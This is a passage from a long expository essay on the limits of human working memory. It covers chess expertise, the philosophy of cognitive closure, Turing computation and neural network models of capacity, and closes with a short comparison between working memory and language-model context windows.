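Unlike a 64-square mental board, a template is available only when a player recognizes a position that fits it. That explains why random positions are so hard to recall. Templates also explain how many boards players can recall after seeing several in a row for a few seconds each. Strong players can recall more than one but have difficulty with four or five, as expected if each board takes one template and working memory holds three or four templates. Ericsson and Kintsch's single mental board could hold only the last position. They would have to explain recall of the earlier ones by links to existing knowledge, and their theory does not predict how many boards players should be able to recall this way.

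One master practised this task for 150 sessions, using a mnemonic technique to keep the boards apart, and levelled off at around eight boards. Gobet cites this as evidence of a persistent limit. But eight is also about twice the number at which players usually get into trouble, and the master reached it with a deliberate scheme like S.F.'s. Perhaps a player uses templates to take in a board within seconds and a retrieval structure to keep eight boards in order.

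*Retrieval structures and schemata* (Gobet, 2000) summarizes and answers a reply that Ericsson and Kintsch published. They said that they had included studies of expert memory only when superior memory defined the expertise, and that for chess their theory was about choosing moves, not recalling positions. They denied proposing two independent mechanisms and said that the two kinds of link belong to a single integrated memory. They also criticized templates because they understood each slot to hold only a single element, such as one digit. Gobet answered that slots can hold whole chunks, that his approach also covers how players search for moves, and that the 1995 article reads as if it applied to memory experiments in chess and medicine.

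The first part of the reply restricts the theory so that the random boards no longer count against it, but the same restriction excludes most of the chess experiments that had supported it. On slots, the computer models support Gobet's view because they reproduce human performance in detail. Delaney, who has worked with Ericsson, agreed in 2018 that long-term working memory was still a verbal framework with some underspecified predictions, and thought that the field might need both theories or a new one to replace them.

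### Does basic capacity still matter to experts?

If experts use long-term memory instead of working memory, the size of their working memory should make little difference to how well they perform. *The role of working memory capacity in soccer tactical decision making* calls this the circumvention-of-limits hypothesis. Ericsson and Kintsch similarly argued that good readers do well on working memory tests that involve reading because they are skilled at reading, not because they have larger working memories.

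Later results made that hard to maintain. Delaney reports that tests of working memory that involve almost no reading also predict how well people understand a text. But this may be because people who do badly on the tests lose concentration more often, rather than because good readers hold more of the text in mind. In a 2012 study by McVay and Kane, differences in mind-wandering accounted for the whole relationship between test scores and comprehension.

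The best-known test of the hypothesis with experts is Meinz and Hambrick's *Deliberate Practice Is Necessary but Not Sufficient to Explain Individual Differences* (2010). They asked pianists to play pieces they had never seen. The 57 pianists had between 260 and more than 31,000 hours of practice, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Psychologists Defend The Importance Of General Abilities*. Practice accounted for nearly half of the differences in performance. Working memory capacity accounted for some of the rest, and Meinz and Hambrick found no evidence that its effect was smaller in people who had practised more.

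With only 57 pianists, the study could easily have missed a modest weakening of the effect. According to the website Memory Key, an earlier study of 52 accomplished pianists found no effect of working memory capacity on sight-reading. Sight-reading is also a hard test for the theory, because the music is new and the player has little time to store anything.

Studies of baseball knowledge have a similar design. Hambrick and Engle (2002) tested people's memory for a radio broadcast of a fictional baseball game. Hahn and Kellogg (2018) count this among the studies suggesting that a large working memory helps people use what they know, so that those who know a lot gain more from it, whereas circumvention predicts that they gain less. Knowledge does reduce the load on working memory in some ways, however. Writing about baseball interferes less with a second task when students know the game well.

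Other occupations fit the hypothesis better. Hahn and Kellogg describe a study in which spatial ability predicted how well geologists mapped bedrock, but only among those who knew relatively little geology. In another study they describe, pilots who knew more about aviation relied less on working memory. Hambrick and Meinz nevertheless conclude in *Limits on the Predictive Power of Domain-Specific Experience and Knowledge* that capacity predicts performance in complex tasks even among very experienced people. Whether knowledge can make up for low capacity probably depends on the task, since a geologist making a map can return to the same rock but a pianist playing at sight has to keep going.

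### Getting round the visual limit in a few seconds

People may not need years of training to use long-term memory in this way. Adam, Zhao and Vogel (2024), in *Behavioral signatures of the rapid recruitment of long-term memory*, showed 50 people six coloured squares for 0.15 seconds and, a second later, asked for the colour of every square. They did this eight times with the same squares, and told participants in advance that the squares would repeat. People got an average of 2.8 squares right on the first showing, which is typical of working memory. They passed the usual limit on the second showing and were close to perfect by the eighth.

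Knowing about the repetition seems to matter. In a 2004 experiment, Olson and Jiang showed the same display 24 times among others without telling participants, who did no better than if it had been new. The participants who did improve also began to pause after every two or three answers, as if they were fetching one small chunk after another from long-term memory. S.F. did something similar on a much larger scale. Their working memory did not grow either, and they needed several looks at something an expert might store in one.

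### More facts, or more variables?

S.F.'s task was simpler than grasping a concept in one respect, because random digits are unrelated to one another and the parts of a concept are not. He did notice some relations between his groups. If one mile time followed another, he noted which was faster, and he sometimes thought of a mile time followed by a two-mile time as the first half of the longer race. Chase and Ericsson think that he saw such relations because he had both groups in mind at once while he was coding the second. He stored nearly all the digits, but only the relations that he noticed at the time. An hour after a list, he could usually say how he had coded a group and often where it had been, but almost never which group came next, unless he had noticed a particular link between them.

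Long-term memory could also help S.F. find relations. When he heard a second near-record mile time, he often remembered the first, however far back it was, and coded the new time as a tenth of a second slower. An expert's knowledge can therefore prompt them to retrieve two elements from distant chunks and compare them. But S.F. still retrieved only about two groups at a time.

Understanding also takes more than quick access to all the parts. In an experiment Delaney describes, Ericsson and Harris trained a woman with no chess experience to memorize positions. After 50 hours she could put the pieces back in their places, but what she remembered was no use for playing. A chess player has to remember how the pieces affect one another and the next move, and learning to do that takes far longer.

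None of these experiments tested whether expertise lets people relate more variables in a single step. The nearest evidence is Halford's experiment with bar graphs, in which even people who were used to such data failed with five variables, although they may have had little practice with interactions that large. A doctor who knows a patient's history well might be able to recall any of 50 facts within a second or two. This recall is enough when the diagnosis depends on how three of them combine. If it depends on how seven combine, the doctor can compare a few at a time, store each result safely in long-term memory, and so work through a much larger problem without paper. But the theory gives no reason to think that the doctor could hold all seven facts and the relations between them in mind at once.

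## Does a limit on what is held at once limit what can be understood?

A doctor who compares seven facts two or three at a time may reach the right diagnosis without ever holding all seven in mind at once. If that counts as understanding the case, a small working memory slows understanding but does not prevent it. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether there are truths that people can never understand. They call a mind cognitively closed to a concept or theory if its make-up prevents it from ever grasping it. Few of them were thinking of working memory, and a larger working memory would not remove most of the limits they describe.

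### Arguments that some truths are out of reach

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued in 1983 that any mind with a definite structure is bounded. Anything that learns must have some structure from the start, and Fodor found it hard to see how that structure could fail to restrict what the learner can believe. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar conclusion from language, as Vlerick (2014) recounts in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*. Chomsky thinks that children are born with a grammar that fits only some of the possible languages, and that people have an inborn capacity for science that fits only some of the possible theories. He calls questions within the range of this capacity "problems" and those outside it "mysteries".

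Fodor also held that all simple concepts, even "proton", are innate, and that people form new concepts only by combining them. Nothing guarantees that these innate concepts include every one that a true physics needs. Suppose a mind has ten simple concepts and can combine three at a time, which gives 120 combinations. If it could also combine four at a time, it would gain another 210, but it still couldn't grasp a truth that required an eleventh simple concept.

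McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, defines closure by how a mind forms concepts. Monkeys can presumably never form the concept of an electron, though electrons are no less real. He imagines a mind that works as David Hume thought human minds do, copying every idea from something the senses have presented. Such a mind could never think about atoms, though it might notice that something about matter needed explaining and stay puzzled forever. Extra memory would not help, because it would only hold more copies of what the mind had already perceived.

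McGinn believes that humans are in this position with consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain why brains are conscious, but that people cannot find it by introspection, which reveals their experiences but not how these depend on the brain. He later suggested a more general obstacle. People understand things by identifying basic elements and the laws by which they combine, as in physics or geometry, but he thinks conscious states are not combinations of brain parts in this sense. Vlerick doubts that existing science always works this way, and mentions economics and epidemiology as exceptions.

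In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn's papers in the London Review of Books, Fodor summarized McGinn as holding that people are either not smart enough for the problem or, "what maybe comes to the same thing", smart in the wrong way. The two are different when the limit is working memory. Someone who is not smart enough may need only more working memory, or more paper, while someone who is smart in the wrong way, like a mind of Hume's kind, needs another way of forming concepts.

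Thomas Nagel's argument is less specific about the cause. Edward (2009) explains in *Nagel on Conceivability* that Nagel was attacking the view that people must be able to conceive of whatever exists. Nagel imagined people whose mental age stays at nine for life. Ordinary adults can conceive of things that these people never will, and there might be beings whose understanding exceeds that of ordinary adults by as much. In his 2012 book *Mind and Cosmos*, Nagel again wrote that the truth may be out of reach because of "our intrinsic cognitive limitations" and not just because of humanity's present stage of development (quoted in The Marginalian, 2012).

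The anonymous questioner in AskPhilosophers' *Do you think that there are things humans cannot understand* attributes to Nagel the example that nine-year-olds cannot understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. The questioner objects that nine-year-olds are very smart and may lack only time and information. Nobody can test whether someone who had a nine-year-old's brain for life and kept learning would still fail to understand the equations, but the measurements of capacity are suggestive. In Cowan's study with ignored digits, fourth graders, who are nine or ten, held 3.0 digits on average and adults held 3.5. Half a digit seems too small a difference to separate people who can learn Maxwell's equations from people who can't. Either knowledge or other abilities that develop after age nine matter more than Nagel's comparison suggests.

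Nagel's argument does not persuade Edward, because it only explains why the possibility seems natural and does not answer his opponents' reasons for rejecting it. His own example comes closer to a limit on working memory. A child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain, and show on the board, that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves, but the child cannot follow. The child has every concept in the explanation, including "king", "move" and "checkmate". Edward supposes that something about this child's mind will always prevent them from following such explanations unless the position is fairly simple. Superior beings might likewise have explanations that use only human concepts but that no human could follow.

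Edward does not specify what is wrong with the child's mind, but there could simply be too many possibilities for a small working memory. If the losing player has three possible replies at each of three turns, the game can go 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways, and the winner needs 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 prepared moves to cover them all, which few people could keep in mind. A child with a pencil, however, could list the 27 lines and tick each one off after playing it through to checkmate. The child would then know that the player was right to resign, and could answer any question like "But what if he moves here?" Edward can reply that the child still does not see how the attack works. Perhaps the king has only two ways out and one bishop covers both. If so, the child needs to discover that pattern, which would probably take up much less room in working memory than the 27 lines.

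### Having a true theory without finding it intuitive

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn uses "understanding" in two senses. In the first sense, people understand part of the world if they have a coherent set of ideas that represents it accurately. In the second, they understand a theory if they grasp it intuitively. Each can occur without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, is easy to grasp but false. People might also be able to state, test and use a true theory without ever finding it intuitive, a possibility that Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn overlooks.

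Vlerick and Boudry base this charge on how McGinn describes the problem of consciousness. He calls the link between brain and mind "eerie" and writes that "the head spins", which is evidence about how people feel when they think about it. He then concludes that the true theory is inaccessible. To establish that, he would have to show that no future science could produce it, and Vlerick and Boudry point out that he hardly discusses brain research. They claim only that McGinn's argument fails to show that some truths are beyond human discovery, not that people can discover every truth.

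People can use quantum mechanics without finding it intuitive. In a standard experiment, a half-silvered mirror gives a single photon two possible paths, and a second such mirror brings the paths together in front of two detectors. For each detector, physicists add a number for one path to a number for the other and square the sum to get the probability that the photon arrives there. At the first detector the sum is ½ + ½, so the probability is 1. At the second it is ½ − ½, so the probability is 0. If the photon took one path or the other at random, each detector would register it half the time. The arithmetic is easy and experiments confirm the result, but most people find it baffling that opening a second path can stop a photon from arriving somewhere.

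This example is strange but small, since it involves only two paths and two numbers for each detector. A national railway timetable is the opposite, because every entry is easy to understand but nobody can keep the whole timetable in mind. Vlerick and Boudry's distinction therefore concerns a different obstacle from the limit on working memory, though part of their reply also applies here. If people can have an accurate theory that they don't find intuitive, they can also have one too large for anyone to hold in mind, because they can write it down and test its predictions.

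It is less clear, however, who understands a large theory. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a proof of more than ten thousand pages by about a hundred mathematicians. As a community, they have a coherent and accurate set of ideas, but it does not follow that any one of them does. The claim "we can represent it" may therefore be true only of the community.

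### What tools add to a mind

In his 2014 article, Vlerick accepts that the structure of human minds limits how they can represent things, but denies that it limits which things they can represent. One creature might locate a point by coordinates, and another by dividing space into nested frames. Perhaps neither can think in the other's way, but both can pick out the same point.

On a chessboard, the first creature would describe a square as column 6, row 3. The second would say that it is in the lower right quarter of the board, in the upper left quarter of that, and in the lower right quarter of that. Both descriptions are exact, but the coordinates make it obvious that the squares in columns 4 and 5 of row 3 are next to each other. In the second system, those squares are "lower left, upper right, lower right" and "lower right, upper left, lower left", which differ at every stage. The second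 creature can work out that they touch, but is much less likely to notice. Vlerick's argument therefore shows that two minds can reach the same facts in different ways, but not that both can find the relations between those facts equally easily.

His second objection is that Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn consider only the unaided mind. McGinn once used flying as an example of something humans should not attempt, and Vlerick replies that people fly in aeroplanes. With pencil and paper, a ten-year-old can solve problems that an adult could not solve without them. Science depends on such aids, including writing, mathematics, instruments and computers, and on cooperation between people and generations.

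McGinn could answer that tools add power but cannot supply a missing kind of concept. Vlerick thinks tools can change how people reason, and gives Einstein as an example. Kant held that the human mind can only conceive of space and time as absolute and independent of each other. If that had been true even of people with mathematics and telescopes, relativity would have been unthinkable. The example shows how unreliable such predictions have been, but it does not guarantee that tools will remove every obstacle. Vlerick claims only that proving closure requires showing that no possible tool could overcome it, which none of the three has done. That standard is fair, but probably nobody could meet it, since it requires knowing every tool that people might invent.

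Tools can also let people use a concept whose basis they lack. Vlerick takes an example from the philosopher Rellihan, in which a colour-blind man learns to pick out red things by asking his wife. Rellihan counts this as acquiring the concept "red". Vlerick disagrees, but thinks the man has gained access to the same things as everyone else. The man can use "red" in his reasoning, for instance to work out which tomatoes are ripe, but he has to ask his wife what makes two reds alike. Much of what people know about science is like this, because they rely on experts to recover the parts of the concepts they use.

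### Deutsch's argument that people are universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing, believes that people can understand anything that any other being can understand. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that the human brain is a universal computer, so only speed and memory limit which programs it can run, and people can add more of both. He says that if someone builds a device that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

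Deutsch is answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that extraterrestrials might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that humans cannot, just as apes cannot understand quantum mechanics. Rees might say that they have special brain parts for this. Deutsch replies that any such part affects the rest of the brain only by sending signals and altering chemicals. He argues that an artificial device that computed the same signals and changes could replace it, so a person with the device could think whatever the extraterrestrials think.

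The computational part of this argument goes back to 1936, when Alan Turing based his definition of computation on a clerk who works with pencil and paper and can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance. A Turing machine has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape divided into squares, each blank or containing a symbol from a finite set. At each step, the machine reads one square. The symbol there and the machine's current state determine what it writes, which way it moves and what state it enters next.

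For example, a person can add one to any binary number by starting at the right-hand end and following two rules. If the digit is 1, they change it to 0 and move left. If it is 0, or there are no digits left, they write 1 and stop. Applied to 1011 (eleven), the rules change the last two digits to 0 and the next to 1, giving 1100 (twelve). The same rules work for a number with a million digits, and the person needs to keep in mind only the current digit and what to do with it.

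Turing also showed that a single table of rules is enough for every computation, because the tape can contain a description of any other machine for the first one to imitate. In 1962, Marvin Minsky described a universal machine with only seven states and four symbols, and therefore at most 28 rules. A person with the table on paper would have to remember the current state, the symbol and the rule that applies, or about three chunks. A working memory of four chunks is therefore enough for a person to carry out, step by step, any computation that a computer can, given enough paper and time and no mistakes.

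This result does not cover thinking that is not computation, if there is any. It also concerns running a program that somebody already has, whereas explaining something new requires finding the explanation. Deutsch himself guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. If so, apes already have good enough hardware yet do not explain anything, so the case for universal explainers must depend on the software.

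Deutsch does not think that animals have even a limited form of human creativity. Patel suggests that a cat is testing a theory when it jumps onto a door handle to open the door. Deutsch answers that a sophisticated inborn program can produce such behaviour in situations new to the cat. He sees storytelling and explanation as creative in a way that this is not. Even if he is right about cats, a mind could be able to create some explanations and not others. Patel also asks whether the roughly one in five Americans who cannot total a bank deposit slip could learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch says they could, because apart from brain damage the differences lie in culture and in what people want to learn. He compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to study. That may be true of many of them, but it is hard to think of a result that would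 count against the claim, because Deutsch can attribute any failure to learn to a lack of motivation or the wrong background.

### Finite lives and finite memories

The computational result assumes enough paper and time, but people have limited amounts of both, so they can follow a large computation by hand only in principle. Someone who carried out one step per second, eight hours a day for 50 years, would complete about 526 million steps. A processor that does a billion steps per second would finish the same work in about half a second.

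Deutsch accepts that nobody could finish certain computations, such as some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. With 30 cities there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible round trips, and a computer checking a billion of them per second would need roughly ten thousand times the age of the universe. But this limit applies to every physical mind, not only to human ones. It also depends on the method, because better algorithms find the shortest route through 30 cities in seconds without checking them all. The AskPhilosophers questioner similarly argues that nobody can calculate perfect play in chess, but that this is nothing like failing to understand the rules or the difference between good and bad moves.

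Deutsch's other reply is that people can add speed and memory. Patel questions whether they can expand a brain so easily, and even if they could, it matters where the memory is added. A notebook or a computer lets a person store more but leaves their working memory unchanged, while an implant that let them hold 40 chunks at once would increase it. If a person needed the implant to understand some theory, the theory was beyond them before they had it. Edward observes that Nagel would no longer count such a person as one of "us". Nagel's claim that humans might never conceive of some truths is therefore compatible with Deutsch's claim that humans could change so as to conceive of them.

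### Who understands, the person or the person with the paper?

John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, suggests that a person could carry out every step of a superior being's reasoning without understanding any of it. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and by following the rules he writes answers as good as a native speaker's, with no idea what any of it means. Searle himself used the example to argue that a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program.

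The best-known answer is that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rulebook and do everything in his head, and still would not understand. Many philosophers reject that reply because a memorized program might produce a second understanding alongside the man's own. The dispute hardly matters for the question about human concepts, because if the understanding belongs to the whole system, the man has enabled something else to understand Chinese without learning any himself.

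A better reply is that people usually understand what they are doing on paper, while the man in the room does not. A mathematician who fills ten pages with algebra knows what the symbols stand for, can explain why each step is allowed and can tell when a result looks wrong. She will forget most of the intermediate lines, but she may remember that two terms cancelled because the problem was symmetrical, and she can use that fact the next day without the paper. The man in the room learns nothing like this, however many questions he answers. A child who can do long multiplication but not explain it is somewhere in between, and can understand it better by learning why the second line ends in a zero.

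So the Chinese room shows that being able to carry out the steps is not enough for understanding, though it does not show that understanding has to take place without paper. The computational result guarantees only the ability to carry out the steps. Someone who followed the brain of one of Rees's extraterrestrials neuron by neuron would see numbers change according to rules, but would not see the extraterrestrial's reasons unless they could also find a description of the process in terms of beliefs and evidence. Turing's proof does not guarantee that such a description exists in a form short enough for people to use.

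### What notation and diagrams do

The most obvious use of writing is to store things outside the head, as in long multiplication. Writing also lets people recheck a step much later or hand it to someone else.

Notation can also pack several relations into a symbol. In 1865 Maxwell set out his theory in 20 equations. In the 1880s Oliver Heaviside restated the core of it in the four that students learn today. One of these is ∇ × **E** = −∂**B**/∂*t*, which relates the way an electric field **E** circulates around a point to the rate at which the magnetic field **B** is changing there. It stands for three separate equations, one for each direction in space. The first of them is

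∂*E*ᶻ/∂*y* − ∂*E*ʸ/∂*z* = −∂*B*ˣ/∂*t*.

A physicist can treat the left-hand side of the short version as one item and unpack it when a calculation requires the separate directions. Someone who has only learnt to copy the symbol ∇ cannot do this, so good notation alone would not help Nagel's nine-year-olds.

A diagram can let people see a relation they would otherwise have to infer. Suppose Dana is taller than Ed, Ben is taller than Cal, Ana is taller than Ben, and Cal is taller than Dana. Who is taller, Ana or Ed? Someone solving this in their head has to remember the first two facts separately until the others connect them. On paper, they can write D–E and B–C separately, add A in front of B, and join the two pieces when they reach the last fact. The puzzle stated only four of the ten comparisons between the five people, but the line A–B–C–D–E shows them all, because the taller person in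 any pair comes first.

Each step still uses working memory. To add A to the line, the person has to keep in mind that Ana is taller than Ben and find B on the page. To use the finished line, they have to remember which two people they are comparing and which end is taller. The diagram works because no step involves more than a few things and the person can see the order of the letters without reasoning.

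Having everything on paper may help little if the diagram does not break the problem up in this way. Halford's participants could look at the bar graphs and did not need to remember any values, yet they still struggled as the number of variables rose. A page also has only two dimensions. Colour and size can represent two more variables, but a reader who has to combine all four may do no better than with a table.

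### Which kinds of grasping have a limit?

If grasping a concept means holding it all at once, people certainly have a limit on what they can grasp. The evidence comes from experiments on memory and reasoning, not from the arguments about closure. Of the philosophical examples, only Edward's chess-playing child clearly involves this limit. Paper, tools and universal computation don't remove it, because they leave working memory as small as before. Only the kind of addition to the brain that Deutsch describes would remove it.

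To use a concept as a chunk, a person must be able to recover its parts. If Fodor or McGinn were right that people lack some of the basic concepts they would need, people could not do this for certain theories, however much memory they had. Neither has shown that there are such theories. Vlerick and Boudry show that an unintuitive theory can still be available to people, and people have learned to chunk ideas in relativity that once seemed unthinkable and a theory of electromagnetism that once took 20 equations. This does not prove that every truth can be chunked. Most functions of ten yes-or-no answers cannot be, and a theory might resemble them.

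Turing's result implies that a person could, in principle, work through anything a computer could do. In practice, time runs out, and the Chinese room shows that a person can follow every step without learning anything about the subject. Deutsch draws the stronger conclusion that people could come to explain whatever any other mind can explain, but this does not follow from Turing's result and remains a conjecture.

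The four-colour theorem shows that people can understand a proof in some senses without holding all of it in mind at once. The theorem states that four colours are enough for any map in which neighbouring countries must have different colours. A version of the proof published in 1997 supposes that some maps need five colours and takes the smallest of them. This map must contain at least one of 633 arrangements of countries. But any map containing one of these arrangements can be reduced to a smaller map that also needs five colours, which contradicts the assumption that the first map was the smallest. A computer checked the 633 cases. Mathematicians can follow this strategy, check any case and use the theorem as a single item in other proofs, but nobody holds all the cases in mind together. Some mathematicians complained that the original computer proof of 1976 did not show them *why* four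 colours are enough. Seeing all 633 cases at once would answer that complaint only if the cases had something in common that people miss when they check them one at a time.

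## Why working memory is small, in brains and in artificial networks

Nobody can hold 633 cases in mind at once, but some other mind might hold 40. Whether anyone could build such a mind depends on why people hold only about four. If the only obstacle is a shortage of energy or neurons, an engineer could supply more. If a larger working memory makes a mind worse at something else, or is too hard to learn to use, more hardware will not be enough.

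### Energy, noise and rhythm

The simplest explanations concern the brain's hardware. On the usual view, neurons hold an item in working memory by continuing to fire, which uses energy. Each neuron is also unreliable, so the brain needs many of them to represent a feature such as colour precisely. If the neurons' errors are independent and average out, halving the overall error takes four times as many neurons. When several items share a fixed number of neurons, each extra item makes the others less precise.

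Brain rhythms could also limit working memory. Lisman and Idiart proposed in 1995 that the neurons for different items fire in turn, one item per cycle of a fast rhythm, and that a slower rhythm restarts the sequence. If the fast rhythm runs at 40 cycles a second and the slow one at six, each slow cycle has room for six items.

These explanations are plausible, but they don't show why the limit is so low. *Capacity Constraints*, a set of Princeton lecture slides, asks why the limit is so strict in a brain with about 30 billion neurons. The same brain stores a huge amount in long-term memory. Energy demands and noise may well make each extra item harder to hold, but it is still puzzling that evolution has not devoted more of the brain to something so useful.

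### Why codes that generalize interfere with one another

Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue in *No Coincidence, George* that working memory is small because people are good at dealing with things that are new to them. Their example is the change-detection test, in which people must remember where each coloured square was.

A brain could have a separate code for every combination of colour, shape and place. With ten of each, it would need 1,000 codes. Or it could have ten codes for colours, ten for shapes and ten for places, and combine them as needed. This second scheme is compositional, because it represents new things by recombining shared parts. It needs only 30 codes, and it can represent a purple triangle in the bottom left corner the first time one appears.

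Compositional codes become ambiguous when there are several items. A red square on the left and a green one on the right activate the codes for red, green, left and right, but so do a green square on the left and a red one on the right. To tell the two displays apart, the brain has to bind each colour to its place, and must do so within moments because the combination is new.

People also generalize by representing similar things in similar ways. Someone who learns that red berries are poisonous will probably avoid orange ones too, which is easier if the codes for red and orange overlap. But the more the codes overlap, the less noise it takes to confuse the two colors.

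### The argument in bits

Frankland and colleagues make this precise with information theory. Suppose that a brain represents each of about 1,000 items by a string of 1,000 bits, and that noise occasionally flips a bit. If the strings for any two items differ in at least *d* places, the brain can recover the right item by choosing the closest string, as long as noise flips fewer than *d*/2 bits. Items are therefore easiest to tell apart when their strings differ as much as possible. With 1,000 strings chosen so that every pair differs in nearly half the places, the brain can correct more than 200 flips.

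(Frankland and colleagues put the greatest possible distance at almost 1,000 places, using a formula called the Singleton bound. Strings of bits cannot get near that bound, because at least two of any three strings must agree in each place. Their argument still works with the smaller figure.)

Suppose the items are shades of colour, and similar shades have similar strings. The simplest arrangement puts the shades in a row, from a string of all 0s to a string of all 1s. Neighbouring shades then differ in only one place, so a single flip there turns one into the other. Such a flip can make someone misremember which of two similar reds was on the left, though they could still tell whether a berry was reddish.

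Combining features also brings strings closer together. If half of each string represents colour and the other half represents location, two squares of the same colour can differ only in the location half, so they differ in at most about 250 positions instead of 500. With four features, two items that share three of them differ in at most about 125. Holding more items at once also makes confusion more likely, because four items form six pairs and eight form 28.

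In a simulation, Frankland and colleagues gave items two features with 256 possible values each. They measured how well the system could judge which of two items was more like a third, and how well it could identify one item among many. With almost no overlap between the items' codes, the system could identify any of 256 items, which takes eight bits. As the overlap increased, similarity judgements improved up to a point, but however many items there were, identification fell to at most three bits, which is enough to distinguish eight items.

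The trade-off disappears without noise, but very little noise is enough to produce it. In an earlier version of the simulation with no added noise, the computer's rounding errors produced the trade-off.

Frankland and colleagues also built a model network of neurons that binds colours to places. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with up to three or four squares and then declined sharply, as people's does. The same design reproduced Miller's result with tones and people's ease in counting up to about three dots. The researchers conclude that the similar limits in these tasks are not the coincidence Miller suspected. Matching three tasks with one design is better evidence than matching one, but they chose how the network represented colours, tones and numbers. Slot and resource models can also produce a decline after a few items.

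### Where the number four comes from

In *Bound by Semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026) worked out the trade-off exactly for a simpler kind of memory that can detect only whether two things are alike. On a colour wheel, for example, a fraction *b* of all colours might count as "like" any given colour.

Suppose that a memory holds two random colours, and that any two random colours count as alike with probability *b*. The first task is to judge which of the stored colours is closer to a third random one. The memory determines the answer if exactly one of the two is like the third, which happens with probability 2*b*(1 − *b*). Otherwise the answer is a guess, so it is right with probability ½ + *b*(1 − *b*) overall. In the second task, which tests identification, an experimenter shows one of the two stored colours again and asks which it is. The correct colour always counts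 as alike, but with probability *b* the other one does too, and the answer is then a guess. It is right with probability 1 − *b*/2 overall.

If *b* is close to zero, the memory identifies colours perfectly but can only guess about similarity. Its judgements of similarity are best when *b* is one half, which makes it right 75% of the time on both tests. With *n* colours in memory, the probability of identifying one correctly is

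(1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ) / (*nb*).

When *b* is one half, this is 47% for four colours and 25% for eight. If the experimenter asked about every colour, an average of 1.9 out of four answers would be correct, and 2.0 out of eight. The average number correct never exceeds 1/*b*, however many colours the memory holds.

This looks much like a fixed capacity, although the memory has no slots. But the ceiling is four only if *b* is one quarter, and the argument doesn't require that value. The trade-off can explain why there is a low ceiling, but the number depends on how broadly a mind generalizes. Nurisso and colleagues also left out compositional codes, which are half of Frankland's argument.

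### Combinations with codes of their own

Frankland and colleagues allow one exception. If a combination occurs often enough, the brain can learn a separate code for it. They suggest that Miller's chunks are such codes. Someone who knows the abbreviation FBI has a code for those three letters in that order, and does not have to bind each letter to its position every time. Because these codes overlap little, a person can use several at once with less risk of confusion, which may be why people can talk while driving a familiar route.

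The disadvantage is that each code takes practice to learn and is useful only for its own combination. Nobody could learn one for each of the 65,536 items in the simulation. When people lack the right codes, they can avoid interference by dealing with one item at a time, which is slower. The latest version of *No Coincidence, George* extends the argument to the number of tasks a person can do at once. On this view, people attend to unfamiliar tasks one by one because those tasks share codes and would interfere with each other if done together.

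The argument assumes that all the items in memory share the same codes and that the mind finds them by their content. Engineered systems need not work this way. A computer can use the same compositional code for colours to store "red" at one address and "orange" at the next without confusing them, because it finds each by its address. A brain might also have separate stores, but it would have to learn what to put in them and where to look.

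### Learning to use more stores

In *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, Soni and Frank (2025) studied how hard that is. Their model has several stores, which represent clusters of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as gates that control which items enter each store and which store the network reads. The real prefrontal cortex has far more than four such clusters, so Soni and Frank doubt that a shortage of them explains the limit on working memory.

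The network receives up to four coloured bars as input, one after another, each at a different angle. It then receives a grey bar at one of those angles and has to output the colour that went with it. The closer its answer, the larger its reward. If the reward is larger than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the gating decisions that led to it, and if the reward is smaller, a dip in dopamine weakens them.

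Learning is difficult because the network has no way to separate the decisions that led to a right answer from those that led to a wrong one. If it correctly puts green in one store but later reads another, it gets the answer wrong, and the dip in dopamine weakens the good decision along with the bad one. More stores also make a successful combination harder to find. A network that put each of four colours in a random store, and then read a random store, would find the right colour 23% of the time with two stores but only 10% with eight.

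Some of the networks could also chunk similar colours, such as two shades of blue, by holding a blend of them in one store. This left more room for other colours but made the blended ones less precise. Chunking also made the network use the same store more often, so rewards for using it accumulated faster.

In the key comparison, networks without chunking had eight stores, twice as many as they needed for four items, while networks with chunking had two. The eight-store networks guessed slightly less often but gave no more precise recalls. When they recalled a colour, they read from 2.53 stores on average, compared with 1.08 for the two-store networks. If the right colour is at 100 degrees on the colour wheel and another store contains a colour at 140 degrees, a network that reads both may answer 120. That answer is close enough to earn some reward, which reinforces reading the wrong store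 as well as the right one.

The comparison is less favourable to the small networks than it first seems, because Soni and Frank's closer analysis of the errors excluded trials on which a network gave no answer. Such trials made up about 24% of the total for the two-store networks but only 12% for the eight-store ones. The result shows that extra stores can go largely to waste, but not that two stores are better overall.

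It also comes from one simple task and one rule for learning which stores to use. Each network learned the task starting from random connections, whereas people understand the instructions and have spent years learning to use their memories. Soni and Frank did not vary how similar two colours had to be before the network blended them. They describe their account of human capacity as somewhat speculative. A learning rule that identified which store had caused an error might let a network make good use of all eight stores.

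### A long context window is not a large working memory

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, offer another way to test these ideas, because they have ample hardware and can handle a wide range of new problems. A model's context window is the amount of text it can use when producing the next word. In many current models, this is hundreds of thousands of words. The text in the window does not fade, so it is like a page in front of a reader rather than the reader's working memory.

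The model uses the text through attention, which gives each earlier position a weight and takes a weighted average of what the positions contain. The closest equivalent to working memory capacity is the number of items the model can keep distinct and use together this way without writing anything down. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering is like a person using pencil and paper.

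*Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that enlarging the context window alone does not make models much better at coping with interference from outdated information.

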